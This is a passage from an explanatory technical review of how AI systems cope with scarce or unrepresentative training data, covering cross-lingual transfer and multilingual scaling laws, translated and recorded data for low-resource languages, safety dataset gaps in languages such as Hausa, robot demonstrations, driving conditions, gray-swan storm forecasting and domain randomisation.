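1. The model splits text into tokens. Languages with a common script share some of them, such as names, numbers and loanwords. Swahili *hospitali* may share a token with English *hospital*.
2. The model represents each token as a vector, so English text helps to train the vectors that Swahili also uses.
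3. Later layers combine these vectors using the same parameters for every language. If two languages order their words in similar ways, what the model learns from one is useful in the other.
4. Sentences with similar meanings can end up with similar internal representations. A classifier trained on English labels may then work on Swahili sentences without Swahili labels.

A training step on language A changes the shared parameters by −η∇L_A, where L_A is the loss on A and η is the step size. The loss on language B then changes by approximately

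−η · (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

If both languages require similar changes to the model, the product in brackets is positive and training on A lowers the loss on B. If they require opposite changes, the product is negative and the loss on B rises.

Chang and colleagues measured the net effect by training more than 8,000 small multilingual models. They gave each one between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of a target language, then added text from ten other languages. They estimated how much target-language text would have had the same effect as the added text.

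With 1 million tokens of the target language, adding 100 million tokens from the ten most similar languages helped as much as adding about 33% more target-language text, compared with 22% for the ten least similar languages. Adding only 10 million tokens made almost no difference, and adding a billion was no better than adding 100 million. At best, then, 100 million tokens of related languages helped as much as about 330,000 tokens of the target language, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. Chang and colleagues conclude that finding more text in the target language may often be more practical than adding text from other languages.

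It is less clear which kind of similarity matters. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, similarity in grammar explained 24.2% of the variation in performance, and adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. Longpre and colleagues found the largest effect for a shared script. They trained models on equal amounts of a source and a target language and computed

score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed) / (tokens a target-only model needed)

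for reaching the same loss in the target language. A score of zero means that the source language neither helped nor hurt, because half of the bilingual model's tokens were in the target language. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. So the average pair interfered, and a shared script only reduced the harm.

The two studies may disagree because their methods differ. Chang and colleagues used a separate tokeniser for each target language, which may have limited the benefit of shared vocabulary. Longpre and colleagues compared models at 42 billion tokens of the target language, which a scarce language could reach only by repeating its text many times. They also measured only 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest. For a language with little more than 1 million tokens of text, Chang and colleagues' result at that size is probably the better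 guide.

Models can transfer poorly to a language even when a related language has plenty of data. Joshi and colleagues cite a test of matching sentences with their English translations in which the error rate was 60.7% for Amharic and 7.8% for Arabic, although both are Semitic languages. They point out that Amharic has nine grammatical features not found in any of the better-resourced languages. Its different script may also have contributed to the higher error rate.

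English can be a useful source even for unrelated languages, because its text covers many subjects. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on Slavic languages together with English, Russian or both. English and Russian helped about equally when they made up no more than half of the data. When the other languages had very little text, Russian was slightly better. Using both gave the best results, which suggests combining a broad source with a closely related one.

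### How languages compete for capacity

A multilingual model uses some of the same parameters for every language, so adding languages can make it worse at each. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. In Chang and colleagues' largest models, which had only 45 million parameters, adding a billion tokens of other languages to a billion tokens of the target language hurt performance in that language as much as removing 63% of its text. In the smallest models, it hurt as much as removing 88%.

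Longpre and colleagues found a milder effect in larger models. From 774 training runs with up to 8 billion parameters, they derived a scaling law for the loss in each language:

L = L_∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

This adds the number of languages, K, to the earlier scaling law for a model with N parameters. D is the number of tokens in the language concerned. The estimate of φ was 0.11, so more languages require a larger model. The estimate of ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model covers more languages.

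For example, going from 50 languages to 200 without reducing performance on any of the original 50 would require a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Each language would have 32% fewer tokens than before, and training would take about 3.8 times as much computation. But the formula assumes that every language has the same amount of text and that no text is repeated. It is therefore more useful for estimating what it takes to support many well-resourced languages than for predicting how well a model would learn a language with a million tokens.

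Foroutan and colleagues found almost no curse of multilinguality in models with 3 billion parameters. They trained on 100 billion tokens, kept English at 40% of them, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages had their natural shares of the data, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When small languages were given a larger share, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. The researchers attribute the curse to models' limited capacity and the noisy text that comes with many scarce languages, not to the number of languages itself. Their results show that a developer can add many languages with little harm to English, but not that the model becomes good at the languages added.

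Giving a scarce language a larger share usually means repeating its text, and repetition has diminishing returns. Longpre and colleagues estimate that seeing D tokens, when only U of them are different, is worth

U · [ 1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ ]

fresh tokens, where λ measures how quickly repetition loses its value. If λ were 0.5, four passes through the text would be worth about 2.6 fresh copies, and no number of passes would be worth more than three. In their experiments, diminishing returns from repetition were already visible for Hindi and Swahili.

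A team working on one low-resource language is almost always better off starting from an existing multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues found that fine-tuning such a model beat training from scratch unless the team could train on at least 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

### Translated and generated text

If a language has too little text, a machine can write more of it. The three main methods differ in which part is real.

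| Method | Real text it needs | What the machine writes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | English | The Hausa text |
| Back-translation | Hausa | The English half of each pair |
| Direct generation | Only a prompt | All of the Hausa text |

Machine translation can add topics that existing Hausa text lacks, and the translated examples can keep their English labels. But translated sentences often keep English word order and phrasing, and their content still comes from English-speaking countries. A translated complaint about health insurance may be in correct Hausa and still be unlike what a patient in Kano would write. Translation can also make a label wrong, for instance when a phrase is insulting in one language and harmless in the other.

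Back-translation is mainly a way to train translation systems. To build a translator from English into Hausa, a developer takes real Hausa sentences, translates them into English with an existing system, and trains the new translator to turn the machine-made English back into the original Hausa. Most translation mistakes are then in the input, and the new system learns to produce sentences that a person wrote. But back-translation cannot provide Hausa on a subject that nobody has written about, so if most of the available text is religious, most of the new pairs will be too.

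With direct generation, a language model writes in Hausa from a prompt. This gives the developer the most control over the subject, but the language and the cultural detail depend on what the model has learned.

All three methods are circular, because the model learned Hausa from the same scarce data that it is meant to supplement. For example, the translator used for UbuntuGuard's policy documents did well in Swahili, which needed the extra data less, but fell below the acceptable score in Hausa. The released dataset still includes the Hausa policies, and discarding translations that scored under 70 would have removed them and left Hausa data as scarce as before.

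Checking the output runs into the same problem. A single native speaker reviewed 20 sampled pairs for each language in UbuntuGuard, and even if all 20 were correct, the true error rate could still be about 14%. Using a language model as the judge takes less labour, but on TukaBench, another dataset in the audit, a model's judgements of Hausa agreed with human ones only 69.4% of the time.

Native speakers can correct machine translations, as they did for TukaBench's prompts. This adds knowledge of Hausa that the translator lacked, and should take less time than writing from scratch, but it doesn't change what the text is about. Onuoha and colleagues also found datasets whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text, when it was translated from English. Teams should check the methods section before treating such data as evidence of how people write.

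A team could use Chang and colleagues' method to test whether machine-translated text is worth adding. The team would train models on increasing amounts of real text, plot their loss on everyday Hausa, and use the curve to estimate how many real tokens the translated text replaces.

### Recording speech with native speakers

The alternative is to pay people to produce new data. Omnilingual ASR, a speech-recognition system that Meta released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including more than 500 that no earlier system supported. Much of its training used unlabelled speech, 3.84 million hours of it in 1,239 languages and 460,000 hours in unidentified languages. Speech recognition also needs transcribed recordings, so Keren and colleagues commissioned new ones, aiming for 10 hours in each of about 350 to 400 languages.

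The team planned to record ten native speakers of each language for an hour each. To get spontaneous speech on varied subjects, it offered them more than 1,500 open questions, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. Speakers could skip questions and go off topic. These recordings address the second shift by adding spontaneous, varied speech, which Bible recordings lack.

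Not every language reached the target. Where there were too few speakers, some recorded more than an hour, which made up for the missing hours but not for the lack of different voices. Some speakers were not comfortable writing their language, so typists prepared the transcripts or digitised handwritten notes. Spelling often varied because many of the languages have no fixed standard. A second supplier checked small samples in 206 languages and found recordings or transcripts under the wrong language code in 20 of those languages.

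Keren and colleagues report that their speech recognition system improves substantially on earlier ones, especially for the languages with the least data. It can also transcribe a language it was not trained on if a user supplies a few recordings with transcripts, though less accurately than one it was trained on. A community could therefore add its own language without a large dataset or expensive computers. The approach leaves out languages without an established writing system.

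Recording speech produces little data compared with web collections, but it can match the benefit of transfer from related languages. If people speak 130 words a minute and a token is about three-quarters of a word, 10 hours of speech gives roughly 100,000 tokens. At best, 100 million tokens of related languages helped Chang and colleagues' small models as much as 330,000 extra tokens in the target language, or about 32 hours of speech. The two methods also work together, because a model pre-trained on many languages makes better use of each recorded hour.

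### Safety in low-resource languages

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and respond carefully to people in distress, mostly using examples in well-resourced languages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites low-resource languages as an example of poor generalisation outside the training distribution, because models tend to be less safe and less capable in them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, also reports that the fewer resources a language has, the less reliably models follow instructions in it.

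*LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier estimate that safety training reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. At those rates, a model that gave harmful answers to 10% of a set of requests before this training would still do so for 5.5% in high-resource languages and 8% in low-resource ones. Newer models may do better. Onuoha and colleagues describe tests from 2026 in which commercial models had a smaller but remaining gap between high- and low-resource languages.

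Their audit suggests one reason why the rest of the gap may be hard to close. Native speakers had written or collected examples for four of the six categories of harmful content in both French and Swahili, but for only two in Hausa. Neither Swahili nor Hausa had any native examples about self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had no labelled examples of self-harm at all, not even translated ones. People often discuss these subjects through euphemism and hints, which translation from English is likely to miss.

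Well-resourced languages can have gaps in their data too, and a small local project can give a low-resource language data that they lack. Swahili, for example, had native data on misinformation from a project about an election, while French had none.

The number of datasets can also overstate a language's coverage. The audit included ten Swahili collections and only eight French ones, but four of the Swahili collections drew on the same pool of tweets, so those four are not independent tests of a model. Labels were also sometimes unreliable. In one Swahili collection, agreement between annotators was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 6 of the 25 language-specific collections reported an agreement figure.

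A dataset's published size may not match what a developer can download. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but Onuoha and colleagues found only 300 in the released files. A claim that a model's safety tests cover Hausa therefore means little unless it includes how many Hausa examples were used, where they came from and how many native speakers checked them.

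## Robots, vehicles and extreme weather

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from, so people usually have to record the training data one movement at a time. Weather forecasters have decades of data, but the most dangerous storms are so rare that the data contains few or none. Developers in these fields have to choose a few conditions to cover, or simulate the ones they cannot record.

### Places and demonstrations for robots

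In imitation learning, a network learns to copy movements that people demonstrate. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes measured how the numbers of places, objects and demonstrations each affect performance. They used a hand-held gripper to record demonstrations, mainly of pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

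The main experiment used up to 120 demonstrations from each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. Robots trained on subsets of these demonstrations were scored from 0 to 1 in eight new environments with new objects. Scores rose substantially with the number of environment-object pairs, but for a given number of pairs they levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair (400 in total for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). Once there were 16 environments, adding more objects in each made little difference.

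The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law in the number of pairs. For the mouse task, the team predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. The robot scored 0.933 with 32 pairs, so the prediction implies an exponent of about 0.5, which means that halving the shortfall would take about four times as many pairs. The prediction is uncertain because the curve has only six data points and the team assumed the shortfall could fall to zero.

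The team then tried 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each on two new tasks. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. The robots succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding towels and 90% at unplugging a charger. Success rates varied between environments, with standard deviations of 17 and 14 percentage points, so a robot could do much worse than average in a particular kitchen.

The method also depended on pre-training. On the pouring task, a robot whose vision network started from DINOv2, a pre-trained image model, scored 0.90, while one whose vision network was trained only on the demonstrations scored 0.03. An afternoon of recording demonstrations was enough only because others had already trained the vision network on a large image collection.

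The 2026 EgoVerse study described earlier also favoured adding scenes, but it measured error in predicting movements. The Tsinghua team found that this error often did not match performance on a real robot.

### Choosing conditions for a driving model

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) describe driving conditions by five factors: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the road users are cars or animals. The values they list for these factors give 96 combinations, too many for most teams to record. They trained driving models on one or a few combinations and tested them on others in VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes a model can drive through.

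Moving from countryside to city and moving from day to night each lowered accuracy by about 31% on average. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10%, and rain lowered it by 7%. The effect of combined changes was not the sum of their separate effects. Moving to a city at night lowered accuracy by 29%, less than either change alone, while changing from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81%. Testing one factor at a time can therefore miss dangerous combinations.

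One experiment used a model built on BLIP-2, a large pre-trained network for images and text. After training only on dry summer days in the countryside, the model succeeded in 100% of tests in those conditions and 60.6% of tests in the city by day. Adding night drives in the same countryside to the training data raised its success rate in the city to 70.1% and lowered its rate on dry summer days in the countryside to 98.3%. The model had still not trained in any city, so more varied lighting seems to have helped it handle a new setting.

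This 9.5-point gain is uncertain. The protocol specifies 100 test drives per condition, and if those were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −4 to +23 points. Using the same routes for both models should make the comparison more precise. Accuracy on city drives in rain fell from 80.7% to 78.7%, and rose to 93.1% only when the training data included city drives.

Mallak and Maalouf also compared smaller models without pre-trained features. All the recordings in the table are of daytime drives in the countryside.

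| Recordings | Training conditions | Average accuracy in other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autumn, dry | 51.5% |
| 5 | Spring, dry | 45.4% |
| 5 | Winter, snow | 50.9% |
| 5 | Summer, dry | 52.4% |
| 14 | Summer, dry | 57.2% |

Training on five summer recordings instead of five spring ones gained 7 points, and increasing the number of summer recordings to 14 gained another 4.8. The paper reports the combined 11.8 points as a gain from scale, although the season also changed. A single autumn recording did better than five from spring. When only one factor changed, the model trained on snow had 98% accuracy, compared with 65% for the one trained on five summer recordings.

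These results support the paper's conclusion that targeted exposure to difficult conditions can partly replace scale. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because "other conditions" depends on each model's training data, so the models were not all evaluated on the same tests.

Pre-trained features made a larger difference than either choice, raising the average from 57.2% to between 84.0% and 88.5%. However, the best model took over two seconds to process each frame, while the simulator runs at 30 frames per second, so the model is currently too slow to use in a car.

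### Removing the strongest storms

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Given the current state of the atmosphere, they predict its state a few hours later, then use that prediction as the next input. Researchers call an extreme event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the available records.

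Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of the weather model FourCastNet. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics, roughly Category 3 to 5 storms. They trained the model five times on each version of the data and tested it on 20 later storms that fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

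| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed only in the test region (Western Pacific or North Atlantic) | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms |

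The second row shows that losing a quarter of the data did not cause the failure. The model trained without strong storms could not extrapolate from weaker ones. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. Its accuracy on ordinary weather was about the same as the full model's, so an average score would not have revealed the problem.

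The reduced data still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released by condensing water, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature differences between air masses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help, because they work the same way. The model trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the full model on 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, but it did worse overall, perhaps because it had fewer strong storms to learn from. Western Pacific storms accounted for about half of the samples removed in the global experiment.

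*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a real event. In April 2024, the Dubai area received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

To find out how, the team fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, while its forecast of the winds and pressure remained accurate. The original forecast had therefore probably relied on training examples of heavier rain elsewhere. Training a model from scratch without those storms would give stronger evidence, because the altered data also taught GraphCast that such storms produce less rain than they really do.

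### Record heat and the choice of forecast

Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that a leading physics-based model consistently beat several AI models on these extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair because they use AI models that give a single forecast.

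A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 70% chance of 34°C and a 30% chance of 42°C, its best forecast is 36.4°C. That is below a local record of 40°C, even though there is a 30% chance of breaking it. A single run of a physics-based model would instead produce one possible outcome, which might be 42°C.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared models that produce many possible outcomes. Between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 exceeded every outcome from the physics-based system, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's share to between 9% and 16%, but its probability forecasts for extremes were still less accurate than the AI models' forecasts.

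This is consistent with the cyclone experiment. Wessel and colleagues defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. Similar heat had often occurred elsewhere or at another time of year, so a model could probably predict many of these records without extrapolating beyond its training data.

### Simulation and domain randomisation

If no region has had a comparable event, or recording one would be too expensive, a team can simulate it. A simulator differs from reality, so training on its output creates another distribution shift. Domain randomisation deals with this by varying the simulated conditions widely enough that real conditions fall within their range.

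In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image, using simulated scenes that they changed for every training image.

| Property | Values in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Camera position | Anywhere in a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around a rough estimate |
| Camera direction | Up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) off in each direction |
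| Field of view | Up to 5% wider or narrower |
| Distracting objects | 0 to 10 |
| Surfaces | Random plain colours, gradients or checks |
| Lights | Random number, position and direction |
| Table height | Fixed |

The simulated images looked nothing like photographs, yet the network located objects in 480 real webcam images with an average error of about 1.5 cm. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter, though the error was three to five times the 0.3 to 0.5 cm measured in simulation.

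*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a mathematical account of why this works. Let x be the properties that matter, such as an object's position, and e the ones that do not, such as its colour. The simulator draws them independently and produces an image o(x, e). Training minimises

average over x and e of L( f(o(x, e)), y )

where y is the right answer, which does not depend on e. Colour then says nothing about position, so the network has no reason to use it. The developer has to know which properties are irrelevant, as when choosing pairs of images to show a model what to ignore.

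The ranges also have to be wide enough to include the real system's values. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that developers usually calibrate the simulator against the real system, then randomise around the result. Suppose a team measures five properties of a robot, such as friction and weight, each with an independent, normally distributed error. If the team varies each property by 1.96 standard errors either way, each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, but the chance that all five do is 77%. To raise that to 95%, the team would have to vary each property by about 2.6 standard errors either way. Wider ranges can make the task harder to learn, and they do not help with effects that the simulator leaves out, such as wear or loose gears.

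Some teams use real data to refine the ranges. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes one method that repeatedly adjusts them until the simulated robot behaves like the real one, and another that gradually makes the simulated conditions harder. The VISTA simulator builds its scenes from recorded drives, so they are closer to reality from the start. However, Mallak and Maalouf tested their models only in the simulator, so their results do not show how well the models would drive on real roads.

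### What a simulator adds and what it gets wrong

A generative model fitted only to weak storms can learn about strong ones only from the weak ones. A physics-based simulator also uses equations that scientists have established from other evidence and that apply to storms of any strength, so it can produce a storm stronger than any on record. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based models a more promising source of the cyclones missing from training data than generative models, which had not yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

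They also describe a way to find rare events without simulating centuries of ordinary weather:

1. Start many runs of a physics-based model.
2. Use a fast AI model to estimate which runs are heading towards an extreme event.
3. Concentrate the remaining computation on those runs.
4. Add the resulting storms to the AI model's training data.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) instead start from a real storm and use gradient descent to find small changes to the initial weather that would make the storm more extreme. They altered Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, to follow a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, though no storm of this kind has been observed to check them against.

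Another idea is to add physical laws to the training loss. In a tropical cyclone, pressure and wind approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance near the centre whether or not its training data included strong storms. Since only the model trained without them failed to predict Category 5 storms, Sun and colleagues concluded that the missing examples were the main cause.

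A model that learns from a simulator also learns the simulator's systematic errors. If a simulator makes every cyclone's winds 10% too weak, a model that copies it perfectly will forecast winds of 63 metres per second for a storm whose winds actually reach 70. Training on more simulated storms only makes the model copy that error more precisely.

ERA5, which is partly the output of a physics-based model, has this kind of error. It underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested two AI models that were trained on ERA5 and then fine-tuned on a different set of weather analyses. One of them, FGN, predicted storm positions better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But both models still underestimated peak winds, forecasting intensities close to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that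 the original training data still influenced the models, although their comparison did not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

A second source of real measurements can help correct such errors. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both atmospheric analyses and a dedicated cyclone database. It predicted intensity better than specialised regional models, even though its input data were much coarser than theirs. A team that trains mainly on simulated data should therefore spend some of its budget on real-world measurements of the quantity it most needs to predict.
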